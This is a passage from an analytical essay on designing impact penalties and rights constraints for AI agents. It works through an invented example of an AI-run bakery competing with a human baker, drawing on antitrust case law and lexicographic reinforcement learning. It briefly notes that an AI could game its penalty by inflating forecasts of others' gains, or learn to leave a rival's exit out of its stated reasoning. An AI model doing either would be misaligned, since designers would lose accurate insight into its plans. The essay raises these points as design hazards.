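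When an AI wins a good that only one party can have, the penalty always registers a loss to somebody else, provided that somebody else would otherwise have had a chance of winning it and the penalty counts that chance. Suppose two translators are equally likely to win a contract worth 90, so each has an expected gain of 45. If an AI enters and all three are equally likely to win, each translator's expected gain falls to 30. Together the translators lose 30, which equals the AI's expected gain. If the AI is certain to win, they lose 90 and it gains 90. The rivals' combined loss equals the AI's gain whatever the odds and however many rivals there are, as long as somebody always gets the contract and it is worth the same to each competitor.

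A penalty on the rivals' losses therefore allows every such bid when β is below 1 and blocks every such bid when β is above 1. The same threshold applies to the bakeries, because the incomes of the baker and the AI's owner add up to 100 both before and after the AI opens. It also applies to the workshop with a single key, where the first agent began to let the other go ahead once its caring coefficient passed 1.

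Jacob Stavrianos proves a more general result in a post on power in multiplayer games. A player's power is the most reward she can expect given how the others play, averaged over the goals she might have. If the players' rewards always add up to the same constant, their total power is at least that constant, and it equals the constant exactly when every player is making the best possible response to the others. For example, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each makes mistakes that a perfect opponent could exploit. Those chances disappear as they improve, and between two strong players, one can gain power only if the other loses it.

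A business can be in the same position as the beginners. Suppose the baker earns 100 and could have earned another 30 by selling in the next street, but never thought of it. If the AI opens there, her income stays at 100, but the most she could earn falls from 130 to 100. A penalty based on her actual income would be zero, while one based on what she could earn would count a loss of 30. Measuring what people could achieve was supposed to be the strength of these methods, but in a market it also penalizes the AI for taking opportunities that nobody was using.

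Stavrianos's theorem applies only to games where the total is fixed. When customers are included, case A adds 90 to the total and case B subtracts 30, so the theorem describes only the contest between the two sellers. A penalty on the rival's loss also covers only that contest. Stavrianos suspects, but does not prove, that players who all want the same thing can all have maximum power at once.

Most real situations lie in between, but rivalry doesn't require opposed aims. A post titled *Summary of the sequence* reports experiments that applied the same idea of power to simulated agents. Agents with unrelated goals tended to compete unless the researchers made an effort to align those goals. This suggests that such penalties would register losses well outside trade.

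### Is all competition forbidden?

A penalty on other people's losses need not forbid competition altogether, but a strict ban on causing any loss would. The ban would block case A, case B and any bid for the translators' contract. Instead of a penalty, Balogh recommends a veto with a similar structure, which removes unacceptable actions however much reward they would bring. If every action is unacceptable, only the least bad ones remain. A veto suits Balogh's simulated world, where harm means giving someone poisoned water or answering a request too late, and the network can usually avoid both. If the veto covered lost income, an AI could sell bread without violating it only where nobody else was selling any.

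A weighted penalty has the same effect only if the weight, β, is high enough for the case. In the original example, any β above 1 keeps the AI out. If the AI's costs fall by 40, β must exceed 1.67. An AI that earned its owner 600 while costing others 60 would go ahead at any β below 10. No finite weight prevents all competition, and the competitors it allows are those that earn the most per unit of loss they cause.

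*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) proposed that an impact penalty should make an agent prefer ways of reaching its goals that have few side effects, or give it a limited budget of impact, rather than forbid all side effects. The paper treated side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities and added, in a passage that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." This doesn't settle case A, because the customers like the side effect but the baker doesn't.

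A budget, unlike a weight, ignores the owner's gain, so falling costs don't change the result. If the AI may cause losses of up to 75 a month, case A is within the budget because it causes losses of 60, and case B exceeds it because it causes 90. But whether an action stays within the budget depends on how much people had to lose. An honest bakery that cost two established bakers 60 each would exceed it, with total losses of 120. A price war that cost a poorer baker only 40, and customers the same 30 as before, would stay within it, with total losses of 70.

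A preference for few side effects can change the AI's behaviour at much lower weights than those needed to keep it out of the market. Suppose the AI could also open on a street with no bakery, where it would earn 50 and cost nobody anything. Without a penalty, it opens next to the baker, because 60 is more than 50. With a weight of 0.2, the site next to the baker is worth 60 − 12 = 48, which is less than 50, so the AI opens on the other street. People there get a bakery they didn't have, and the baker's customers keep paying her current prices.

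*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested simple side-effect penalties at several weights on four tasks in the game SafeLife. Here too, the penalty almost always reduced the agent's task performance, including at weights well below those that stopped the agent, and no single weight was clearly the best. The game has no trade, so we cannot learn from it who would bear the loss of performance in a market.

The penalty might hurt customers on the baker's street by discouraging low prices. Suppose the AI can open next door but charge almost what the baker charges. The owner would gain 45, the baker would lose 30, and customers would gain only 10. Without a penalty, the AI chooses the low prices of case A, which earn 60. With a penalty, low prices are worth 60 − 60β and high prices 45 − 30β, so the AI chooses high prices once β passes 0.5. With β = 0.8, for example, low prices are worth 12 and high prices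 21. Every weight between 0.67 and 1, the range that blocks the price war and admits ordinary entry, leads the AI to open its bakery but avoid undercutting the baker. Compared with low prices, this saves the baker 30 a month but leaves customers 80 a month worse off.

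## Can the penalty be changed so that it separates fair competition from harmful devaluation?

The baker loses 60 a month in both case A (ordinary entry) and case B (the price war), so a penalty based on the size of her loss is the same in both. To separate the cases, the penalty has to depend on some other fact about them. Nobody seems to have built an impact penalty for a market, so the scores that follow are inferences from the invented example, although one of the ideas has a long history in the courts.

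### Leaving prices out, or counting everybody's gains

The simplest change is to exempt every effect that works only through prices. The penalty would apply if the AI's delivery vans blocked the baker's door, but not if its cheap bread drew away her customers. Ordinary competition and the price war would then both score 0, leaving the baker with only the rights constraint to protect her.

This exemption for all price effects is broader than the freedom American law gives traders. For example, the AI could bid up the price of flour until the baker can't afford any. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007), which concerned a similar complaint about sawlogs, the US Supreme Court held that such bidding can be unlawful if it leads the bidder to sell its own products below cost and the bidder has a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later. The exemption would cover bidding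 even when it met both conditions.

Another option is to add up the gains and losses of everyone except the owner, and penalize the AI only if the total is a loss. In case A, the customers' gain of 90 exceeds the baker's loss of 60, so the score is 0. In case B, the baker and the customers both lose, and the score is 90. Any weight above 0.67 now separates the cases, so if the AI's costs fall, the designer can raise the weight without stopping ordinary entry.

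Netting also removes the AI's reason to keep prices high. Charging almost as much as the baker gives a penalty of 30 − 10 = 20. The low prices of case A give a penalty of 0 and earn the owner more, so the AI chooses them whatever the penalty's weight.

Netting leaves the baker with a loss that the penalty doesn't count. In case A, she loses most of her income, but the score is 0 because 300 customers each gain 0.3 a month. The score would still be 0 if she lost all 100 and the customers gained 101 in total. A designer who objects to this could count each unit lost as heavily as two units gained. Case A then scores 120 − 90 = 30 and case B scores 180, and any penalty weight between 0.33 and 2 separates them. The choice of two is a moral judgment about how much more a loss matters than a gain.

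Heitzig and Potham propose an aggregate that would adjust the sum differently. Under one of their axioms, anonymity, the total depends only on how power is distributed, not on who holds it. Suppose, as a simplification, that income stands in for power. If the AI's owner started with nothing, the two sellers go from 100 and 0 to 40 and 60. This is more equal, so it counts as an improvement under their preference for equality. If the owner already had 1,000, the sellers go from 100 and 1,000 to 40 and 1,060, and the same shift counts as worse. Such a rule distinguishes poor owners from rich ones, which may be worth doing, but it treats the two sellers the same way in both cases.

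Netting also has to cover a long period. Suppose the price war in case B lasts six months, during which customers save 120 a month and the baker loses her whole income of 100 a month. A penalty calculated over only those six months would be 0, because others gain on net. Once prices rise, the baker and the customers together lose 90 a month, and the running total turns negative in the eighth month. The AI has to forecast all this itself, and it can lower its penalty by overestimating customers' gains.

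### A floor under the loser

A penalty could ignore ordinary setbacks and count only how far someone falls below a minimum income. If that minimum is 50, then in both cases the baker ends up 10 below it and no customer falls below it. Both cases score 10, so the AI goes ahead with both if the weight is below 6 and with neither if it is above 6.

A floor therefore can't separate fair from unfair competition, but it protects against ruin, which netting doesn't. If the baker had ended with 10 a month, the score would be 40 no matter how many customers benefited. The floor also gives the AI a reason to compete more gently, because a version of case A that left her with 50 would carry no penalty.

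People far above the floor get no protection. A baker earning 500 could lose 450 without affecting the score. For people already below the floor, the penalty should count only the further fall. Otherwise, it would penalize the AI for poverty the AI didn't cause.

### What the baker can still do

A fall in income matters less if the baker can easily start again, so a designer might have the penalty count lost ability to act instead of lost money. Whether she can keep that ability by retraining or selling up depends on what she can sell and what a new start costs. Suppose a working bakery sells for ten times its monthly income, and hers was worth 1,000 before the AI arrived. In case A it is still open and worth 400, while in case B she has closed and can get only 100 for the ovens. If a course that would qualify her for another trade costs 300, she can afford it in case A but not in case B,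 so the penalty separates the two cases. It does not separate them if the course costs 80, which she can afford in both cases, or 500, which she can afford in neither.

The measure of influence used by Yang and colleagues suggests a difference between the cases that depends less on the price of a course. In case B, the baker can cut her prices, change her recipes or open earlier, but whatever she does, the AI will undersell her until she closes. In case A, her choices still affect the result, and she might keep more customers by specializing in cakes. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, her chance of running a bakery again would also be low if the AI would start another price war, even though nobody forbids her to reopen.

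Both calculations require predicting how the AI and the baker would respond to each other. Yang and colleagues simplify this by giving the bystander a fixed way of behaving. A real baker would learn how to respond to the AI, and might hold out longer or come to an understanding with the owner.

The more serious problem is that honest progress can destroy an ability too. A cheap and accurate translation service may leave a translator unable to earn a living from a skill that took her ten years to learn, even if the service's owner never raises the price. A penalty on lost ability would be high, which correctly reflects how serious her loss is, but it would not be evidence that anybody competed unfairly. The penalty can also be low when the conduct is unfair. If the owner in case B paid the baker 500 for her shop instead of fighting a price war, she could afford the course and her ability to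 act might be intact, but bread would still become more expensive.

### The barber and the banker

None of the changes so far takes account of why the AI charges low prices. In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), a barber accused a rich banker of setting up a rival barber shop, hiring a barber to run it, and using his influence to draw customers away, all out of malice. Justice Elliott's opinion for the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that a trader may normally win a rival's customers by charging less. But Elliott wrote that a man commits a wrong if he opens a shop solely to drive out a competitor, regardless of his own losses, and means to close it once he has succeeded, and that calling this competition was "a perversion of terms".

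Elliott himself thought the barber's complaint fell short of this. Apart from its adjectives, the complaint described an ordinary business and didn't claim that the banker was losing money or planned to close. All but one of the other justices held that it was good enough. Their disagreement shows how hard it is to prove a purpose when an honest trader would have done the same things.

*Rights-based justifications for the tort of unlawful interference with economic relations* (Neyers, 2008) quotes Lord Nicholls's remark that *Tuttle v. Buck* "is not the law in England", where a bad motive doesn't generally make a lawful act unlawful. But Neyers also reports an argument for the opposite view by Ernest Weinrib, a Kantian legal philosopher. Weinrib argues that rights give each person freedom to pursue her own ends, and that if someone could use that freedom merely to frustrate another person's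 plans, rights would become a means of subordinating people. Legal philosopher John Finnis regards the English rule about motive as the anomaly, since other parts of English law, such as malicious prosecution, do take motive into account.

In a judgment that Cornell quotes, Justice Traynor of California offers a compromise. He held that ill will doesn't matter in itself, but can be evidence of whether a person is really protecting an interest of his own. This test is easier to apply to an AI, which may feel no malice but can follow a plan whose only purpose is to remove a rival.

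The rule in *Tuttle* still wouldn't stop the price war in case B, because the AI there seeks profit and intends to stay in the market, while the wrongdoer Elliott described does neither.

### Would it pay if the rival stayed?

Antitrust's *no-economic-sense test* requires no finding of spite. Under it, conduct is exclusionary only if it would make no economic sense for the firm apart from its tendency to eliminate or weaken competition. The US Department of Justice urged the Supreme Court to adopt the test in 2003, and the economist Gregory Werden later defended it at length.

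In case A, the owner gains 60 with the baker still open, so the entry makes sense whether or not she closes. In case B, the owner profits only if she closes. Suppose the price war costs the owner 100 a month for six months, or 600 in total. After the baker closes, the owner earns an extra 70 a month and, ignoring interest, uses 10 of it to pay off the 600 over five years. That leaves the gain of 60 in the example. If the baker had stayed open, the owner would have lost 100 a month for as long as the low prices lasted.

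The AI's plan should only have to earn more than not opening at all. If it had to earn at least as much as its most profitable honest alternative, a generous price cut would fail the test. An owner who could earn 60 in case A but passes half of it on to customers is sacrificing profit, yet nobody would call that predatory.

Regulators often examine costs instead, because they can't easily rerun the market with the rival still in it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (September 2026) explain how the European Union's ban on abusing a dominant position applies to firms that exclude competitors. For pricing, the guidelines normally rely on the *as-efficient-competitor test*. Under this test, an offer is exclusionary if an imaginary rival with the same costs as the dominant firm could not match it without making a loss. The Commission uses the dominant firm's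 own costs for legal certainty, since a firm knows its own costs but not its rivals'.

American courts require a further step, which comes from the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993). Liggett, a small cigarette maker, had revived its business by selling unbranded cigarettes at about 30% below the usual list price. Brown & Williamson responded with its own unbranded cigarettes and offered wholesalers larger discounts. Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices, so that smokers would have less reason to give up expensive brands. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial court tripled before setting the verdict aside.

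The Supreme Court agreed that Liggett should lose. It held that a plaintiff must prove that the rival's price was below an appropriate measure of the rival's costs, and that there was a reasonable prospect of *recoupment*, meaning that the rival could later charge enough to recover its losses. The court accepted that a jury could find Brown & Williamson had intended to harm competition and had sold below cost for 18 months. But Brown & Williamson had only 11–12% of the market, so most of the benefit of higher prices would go to other companies. To recover each dollar it lost, it would have had to raise the industry's profits by about nine dollars.

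The court reasoned that without recoupment, buyers just get cheap goods. Federal antitrust law exists for "the protection of competition, not competitors", and even pure malice by one business towards another doesn't violate it by itself. The barber would therefore probably have lost under *Brooke Group*, unless the banker could later have charged more for haircuts. The price war in case B meets both requirements.

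Competition law often doesn't apply to a single street, which may be why case B is lawful. The European ban covers only dominant firms whose conduct can affect trade between member states. An AI's designer can use the test without those limits.

### Where the tests go wrong

Hemphill and Weiser report in *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing* that predatory pricing claims fell into disuse in the 25 years after *Brooke Group*, largely because the decision's two requirements are so hard to satisfy. The Supreme Court knew they would be, but reasoned that a predator and an honest competitor both begin by cutting prices, so mistaken verdicts would discourage the honest price cuts that the law is meant to protect.

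Under European law, by contrast, the European Commission need not show that a price war would be profitable or has already excluded anyone, as long as the possible effect is more than hypothetical. Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026), a commentary on the new guidelines, objects that officials therefore need only find exclusion plausible, without showing that it is likely to hurt consumers much. Scholars had made a related complaint about an earlier draft. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, that draft departed from the principle of protecting only equally efficient rivals. Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2025) wanted a real commitment to that principle and safe harbours, which are conditions under which a firm can be sure that its conduct is lawful.

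The principle itself has a weakness, because even a less efficient rival can keep prices down. Suppose a loaf costs the baker £2 to make and the AI £1. The AI charges £1.50 until she closes, then £5. It makes 50p on every loaf at the lower price, so an equally efficient bakery would have survived, and that price would have been profitable even if the baker had stayed open. The owner's conduct passes all these tests, although the baker and the customers can end up as badly off as in case B.

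*Brooke Group* gives a reason for tolerating this. A price above the seller's costs usually reflects real efficiency, and where it doesn't, a court can't control it without discouraging honest price cuts. But this reasoning depends on the seller's rivals being able to become about as efficient. Human bakers can't match an AI that has half their costs, so a rule that protects only equally efficient rivals wouldn't protect them.

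Steven Salop, an economist and law professor, objected more broadly in 2006 that the no-economic-sense test judges conduct by its effect on the firm's profits, when the harm that matters is to consumers. A method of excluding rivals passes the test if it costs the firm nothing, however much consumers lose. Defenders reply that a firm needs a rule it can follow, and that it can predict its own profits much better than its effect on everyone else. This reply is weaker for an AI with an impact penalty, because the penalty already requires the AI to predict other people's losses.

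A useful newcomer can also fail the test. Suppose customers in a village like the one in Holmes's example spend 80 a month on bread beyond the cost of ingredients, and each bakery pays 50 a month for rent and fuel. Two bakeries that split the trade equally would each take in 40 and lose 10, while a single bakery would make a profit of 30. A newcomer with better bread would lose money if the old bakery stayed, so its entry makes no sense unless it drives the old one out. Yet the village may well be better off with the better bakery.

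Comparing price with cost avoids that mistake if the cost includes only ingredients, because both shops charge more than their ingredients cost. In *Brooke Group* the two sides agreed to use average variable cost, which covers only expenses that rise with output. But this measure would make the test almost useless against an AI translator, which costs a great deal to develop and very little to run for each extra page. For such industries, the Commission has used a measure that includes the development costs specific to a product.

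The result can depend on which products the calculation includes. Amazon once sold popular e-books for $9.99, which Cornell notes was close to or below what it paid publishers. A court that looked only at the books might suspect predation. But cheap books also attracted people to Amazon's Kindle reader, so the price might have made sense even if every other bookseller had stayed in business.

| Rule | Case A | Case B | Loss-making shop opened from spite, then closed | Price war above the AI's own costs | Better shop in a one-shop village |
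|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, as in *Tuttle* | allowed | allowed | penalized | allowed | allowed |
| No economic sense | allowed | penalized | penalized | allowed | penalized |
| Price below the seller's variable cost | allowed | penalized | penalized | allowed | allowed |
| Price below variable cost, with recoupment | allowed | penalized | allowed | allowed | allowed |

(The table assumes that the spiteful owner charges less than each haircut costs to provide.)

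### Evidence from the AI's plan

Courts infer a firm's purpose from old memos and from witnesses who have a reason to leave things out. An AI that plans explicitly could provide better evidence, because its plan might include the price of bread next month, the date when the baker is likely to close, and the higher price that follows. A designer could also change the AI's model so that the baker never closes, and recalculate the profit. In case A the owner still earns 60 a month, but in case B the owner loses 100 a month for as long as the price war continues. This test doesn't rely on the AI's own account of its purpose, and it uses the same kind of simulation that some impact measures already need.

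A designer can also reject a plan before anybody loses a customer, whereas the authorities in Europe have to wait until a firm acts, because a practice that remains at the planning stage is not an abuse under European law. A designer's mistakes also do less harm than a court's. A wrongly rejected plan usually means one bakery fewer, while Brown & Williamson at one point faced damages of $148.8 million.

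But many learning systems don't produce a plan that anyone can inspect. A system might discover by trial and error that low prices followed by high prices earn a lot, without representing the baker's departure anywhere. If an AI does write out its reasons, they may not be what produced its choice, and penalizing it for mentioning a rival's exit could teach it not to mention one. A designer would be wise to follow the Commission, which treats evidence of intent to restrict competition as relevant but doesn't accept good intentions as proof of innocence.

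The calculation must also use the owner's money rather than the AI's reward. If the owner rewards the AI for every loaf it sells, selling below cost increases that reward whether or not the baker stays in business. The owner could then order the price rise later without it ever appearing in the AI's plans.

A promise about future prices would deal with the price war at £1.50. In 1979 the economist William Baumol proposed that a firm which cuts its price in response to a new competitor should have to keep the lower price if the competitor leaves, unless costs or demand change. An AI under a similar rule could still undersell the baker, but it would have to keep selling bread for £1.50 after she closed. But the rule would also discourage the AI from offering a low introductory price that it couldn't withdraw.

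### Combining the changes

The most promising combination uses three of these ideas. The AI counts only the profit its plan would earn if the baker stayed. One penalty applies to the net loss to everyone except the owner, and another to how far anybody falls below the floor of 50. Suppose the first penalty has a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 3.

In case A the owner's profit doesn't depend on the baker leaving, the net loss is 0, and the baker falls 10 below the floor. The AI's reward is 60 − 0 − 30 = 30, so it opens the bakery. In case B the price war earns nothing unless the baker leaves, so the AI rejects it before the penalties apply. Unlike a weighted penalty, this rejection holds however large the later profits would be. If the AI's costs are so low that it could win a price war without losing money, the net loss of 90 still produces a penalty of 450, far more than an owner's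 gain of 60 or 100.

The drawback of this protection is that the AI would never open the better shop in the village that can support only one. It would also reject some entries that make people richer overall. If customers in case A gained only 50, the net loss would be 10, the two penalties would add up to 80, and the AI would stay out, even though its entry would have made everybody together better off by 50. In effect, the combination requires the owner to share the benefits with buyers. European law similarly requires a dominant firm that defends its conduct as efficient to show that consumers get a fair share of the gain.

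The combination separates the two cases because of a judgement about the baker. In case A she loses 60 a month and gets nothing in return, and the AI may impose this loss because 300 people each gain 0.3. The weight given to falls below the floor sets how far such gains can justify her loss. Anyone who thinks that slightly cheaper bread can't justify pushing her below the floor would set the weight above 6, and the AI would then stay out of case A as well.

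## Should rights come absolutely first, or be weighed against impact?

The plans in the last section were all lawful. An AI may also find unlawful plans that earn more, so a designer who wants both rights constraints and an impact penalty has to decide how to rank them against each other and against the owner's task. Suppose the AI on the baker's street can choose among four plans. The figures are again invented, in units of money per month, and the loss is whatever the chosen impact penalty counts.

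| Plan | Owner's reward | Loss to others | Violates a right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | no |
| Enter gently | 50 | 20 | no |
| Enter at full speed | 60 | 60 | no |
| Sabotage the baker's oven | 200 | 100 | yes |

The same menu leads to four different choices under five possible rules. In the last rule, *P* is the penalty for violating a right.

| Rule | How the plans compare | Choice |
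|---|---|---|
| Rights, then impact, then task | losses of 0, 20 and 60 | do nothing |
| Rights, then task, then impact | rewards of 0, 50 and 60 | enter at full speed |
| Rights, then task minus 0.5 × loss | 0; 50 − 10 = 40; 60 − 30 = 30 | enter gently |
| Rights, then task, with a cap of 30 on loss | 0 and 50; full speed exceeds the cap | enter gently |
| Everything weighed: task minus 0.5 × loss minus *P* | 0; 40; 30; 200 − 50 − *P* = 150 − *P* | sabotage if *P* is below 110 |

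The first rule makes the AI useless. Doing nothing is the baseline, so its loss is always 0, the lowest possible score under a penalty that counts only losses. Unless another plan also causes no loss, the AI does nothing, without considering its task. It would act only if rights required it to. For example, if the AI had contracted to supply a café with bread, the constraint would rule out doing nothing, because that would break the contract. The AI would then bake the bread in whatever way caused other people the least loss.

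The second rule has the opposite fault. The AI would prefer gentle entry if it also earned 60, but if it earned 59.99, the AI would enter at full speed and cost other people an extra 40 to gain 0.01.

Both faults arise because an aim with strict priority lets lower aims decide only between plans that tie on it. Rights can come first without making the other aims irrelevant because a plan either violates a right or doesn't, and three of the four plans tie. Losses and profits vary by amount, so plans rarely tie on them, and giving either strict priority makes the other almost irrelevant.

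The third and fourth rules avoid this, and neither needs a precise setting. With a weight of β on losses, gentle entry beats full speed if 50 − 20β is more than 60 − 60β, or β is above 0.25, and it beats doing nothing if β is below 2.5. Any cap from 20 to just under 60 also leads to gentle entry.

The last rule is much more fragile because a large enough gain outweighs any fixed penalty, as with the price war. If sabotaging the oven earned 1,000, *P* would have to be above 910 to prevent it.

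### How an agent learns an order of priorities

Computer scientists call a strict ranking *lexicographic*, because dictionaries order words by their first letters and use the second letters only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents general methods for training an agent on several rewards in order of priority. The agent should maximize the first reward, then maximize the second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on.

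In one family of methods, the agent learns Q-values for each reward. In each state, it lists the actions whose Q-value for the first reward is within a small tolerance τ of the best. It then shortens the list the same way using the second reward.

The tolerance can let a lower-priority aim affect the choice. Suppose the AI puts its task before impact but treats rewards within 10 of the best as ties. Gentle entry then ties with full speed, and the AI chooses it because it does less damage. But this trade-off is crude, since the AI would give up 10 units of reward to spare other people a loss of 0.01 as readily as a loss of 40.

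Skalse and colleagues prove that these methods find the right policy in a finite world if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' values. Designers generally can't know that difference beforehand. For any other τ, a weaker guarantee covers the first two rewards. The agent's total for each falls short of the ideal by at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100τ, so a small shortfall at each step can add up to one a hundred times larger over the agent's lifetime.

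The researchers tested their methods on three simulated tasks in which the agent first had to minimize a safety cost and then maximize a reward. In a grid with dangerous squares, one of their agents was the safest but never earned any reward. At a busy road junction, none of the algorithms, including several rival ones, learned to avoid collisions much better than an agent that acted at random, though they still increased their reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" when the first aim is too difficult, because they move on to the second. A rights constraint that failed this way would be dangerous, because an AI that couldn't learn to avoid violations would go on to make money anyway. The methods also guarantee a safe policy only at the end of training, so the agent may cause harm while it learns.

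Adding up the rewards is simpler, but Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a low-priority task can dominate a sum if its rewards are large enough. Sabotage therefore scores highest when *P* is below 110. Their method also uses a sum, but it adds minus infinity for any action that falls too far short of the best on a higher-priority task. This amounts to making *P* infinite, so that no reward can outweigh a violation. It also gives all forbidden actions the same score, so an AI that had to either steal a loaf or burn down the shop would have no reason to prefer the theft.

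### Caps and the weights that enforce them

The fourth rule is close to a *constrained decision process*, in which an agent maximizes its reward while keeping the expected total of some cost within a fixed cap. Because the cap applies to the expected cost, the agent can earn more reward by choosing between plans at random. If the AI enters at full speed with probability ¼ and gently otherwise, the expected loss is 15 + 15 = 30, which just meets the cap. The expected reward is 15 + 37.5 = 52.5, compared with 50 for gentle entry alone. An AI that used this policy on many streets would meet its cap on average, but other people would lose 60 on about a quarter of them. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the cap to each plan separately.

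Training algorithms often enforce such a limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, which is a penalty weight that the algorithm sets for itself. After each round, the weight λ changes as follows:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \nu\,(C - \kappa)\}$$

Here *C* is the loss in that round, κ is the cap, and ν sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose ν = 0.001 and the weight λ starts at 0. At first the AI enters at full speed, the loss is 30 above the cap, and the weight rises by 0.03 a round. Once the weight passes 0.25, the AI switches to entering gently, the loss is 10 below the cap, and the weight falls by 0.01 a round. The weight then fluctuates around 0.25, with about three gentle rounds for each one at full speed, the same mixture as before.

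A designer who chooses a cap therefore also chooses a weight. The cap is usually easier to discuss, because people can form an opinion about a loss of 30 a month more easily than about how much profit a unit of somebody's loss should outweigh. Overman and Bayati make a similar adjustment while an AI is running, raising or lowering the penalty's weight to keep bad outcomes near a target rate. Someone still has to choose the cap or the target, and a target rate for rights violations would mean accepting some violations in advance.

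To set a cap, the designer also has to know how low the impact can go. If every available plan has an impact of at least 40 on other people, no plan meets a cap of 30. Under a strict ranking, the agent first becomes as safe as it can and then turns to its task, so the designer doesn't need this knowledge. Skalse and colleagues count this as an advantage.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) ranks safety above reward and caps the safety cost. It is for machines such as self-driving cars, which have to learn from recorded data because trial and error would be dangerous. Training first reduces the safety cost and then increases the reward. The second stage could make the neural network forget what it learned in the first, so a multiplier continues to penalize costs above the limit. A policy counts as safe if its cost is anywhere below that limit.

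LexiSafe stayed below the limit in all 12 simulated tasks in its main test, and on average it earned more reward than each of five rival methods. Two of the rivals also stayed below the limit every time, usually by a much wider margin. In one group of five tasks, LexiSafe averaged 65% of the limit, while a rival called FISOR averaged 14%. An owner who gave safety strict priority would have chosen FISOR, so LexiSafe's success is mainly evidence for caps.

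A further test used a driving simulation with separate costs for crashes and speeding. LexiSafe kept both below their limits whichever one the researchers ranked first. A method that subtracted a weighted sum of the two costs from the reward didn't produce a satisfactory policy, even when a crash counted 5,000 times as much as speeding. Raising *P* may therefore not prevent violations in practice, even where the arithmetic implies it should, although a test of one weighted method in one simulation doesn't show that weighing always fails.

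### The case for putting rights first

These methods can enforce a priority for rights, but they can't justify it. Nozick defends that priority in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, beginning with the distinction between a side constraint and a goal. Someone whose goal was to minimize rights violations would break a baker's oven if that stopped a vandal from breaking two other people's ovens. A side constraint forbids this because it limits what each agent may do, regardless of what others are going to do. Nozick's reason for treating rights as side constraints is that people lead separate lives. If the baker loses her oven so that two other people can keep theirs, she bears the loss in the only life she has, and there is no larger being that has both the loss and the gain.

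A lexicographic agent whose first aim is to minimize the number of violations has a goal rather than a side constraint. If it counts everyone's violations, it will sabotage one oven to stop others from sabotaging two. If it counts only its own violations over time, it will violate a right today to avoid violating two tomorrow. A filter that removes each violating action when it comes up is closer to what Nozick meant by a side constraint.

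John Rawls's theory of justice contains another strict ranking. The post *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* explains that, for Rawls, no amount of wealth can justify a state in infringing personal liberties. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he says such a ranking can work only if the top principles make limited demands that people can satisfy, because otherwise the lower principles never apply. A state can secure equal liberty and then turn to other matters, but it could never finish maximizing welfare. Similarly, in the menu example, an AI can respect every right and still have three plans to choose from, but minimizing losses leaves it with only one.

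*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that an agent that refuses every trade-off departs only slightly from the standard theory of rational choice. This weakens the objection a critic might still raise, that such refusal is irrational. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if she were maximizing the average value of a single number. Strict priority breaks only one of those conditions, continuity.

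Suppose that, among the options on the menu, gentle entry is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than sabotage. Continuity then requires that some gamble between gentle entry and sabotage be exactly as good as doing nothing. If everything is weighed and *P* is 10,150, gentle entry scores 40 and sabotage scores −10,000, so that gamble has about a 0.4% chance of sabotage. If rights come strictly first, no such gamble exists, because any chance of sabotage makes a gamble worse than doing nothing.

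Shakerinava and colleagues turn this refusal into an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every option that is certain to be safe. They prove that an agent with such preferences compares options by their probability of safety, and considers expected reward only if those probabilities are equal. In a finite world with discounting, the agent always has a policy that is deterministic and best from every starting point. Constrained decision processes guarantee neither property, as the example of the AI that enters at full speed on a quarter of its streets shows. Strict priority is therefore a coherent way to decide, though Shakerinava and colleagues think it suits only aims that nobody should trade off, which may be uncommon in practice.

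### When the AI cannot be certain

The menu specifies which plan violates a right, but a real AI would have to estimate this. The recipe it uses might be someone's trade secret, or the lease might break a promise the landlord made to the baker. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a violation at 0.011% for gentle entry, 0.010% for full speed, and zero for doing nothing. Under the Safety First axiom, it does nothing. If a contract rules out doing nothing, it enters at full speed, and other people lose an extra 40 to reduce the chance of a violation by one in 100,000. No AI can estimate its risks that accurately, so errors in its estimates would often decide what it does. When plans are ranked by their probability of violating rights, they almost never tie, so the first aim overrides the others, just as impact did in the first rule.

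Philosophers discovered this problem in theories of absolute moral rules. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to intentionally kill an innocent person, how sure must we be that he isn't innocent before shooting him?

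In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that a defender of strict priority can handle risk in only three ways, and that each one fails. The first is to forbid any act with some chance of breaking the rule. But almost any act might break a forgotten promise, so a rule against breaking promises would forbid almost everything. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to break the rule. Since hardly anything is certain, the rule would almost never apply.

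The third answer is to apply the absolute rule only when the chance of violating a right exceeds a threshold, such as 5%. Suppose two acts each have an independent 4% chance of violating a right, and each does enough good to be permissible. The chance that at least one of them violates a right is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so doing both is forbidden. Huemer finds this paradoxical, because each act was permissible whether or not the agent did the other. Similarly, he argues that an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent seems to forbid having criminal courts at all, because a court that convicts people without absolute certainty will almost certainly punish someone innocent eventually.

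The paradox is worse for an AI that makes many decisions. If each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of violating a right, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of violating at least one, even though every decision is far below the threshold.

### Replies to the problem of risk

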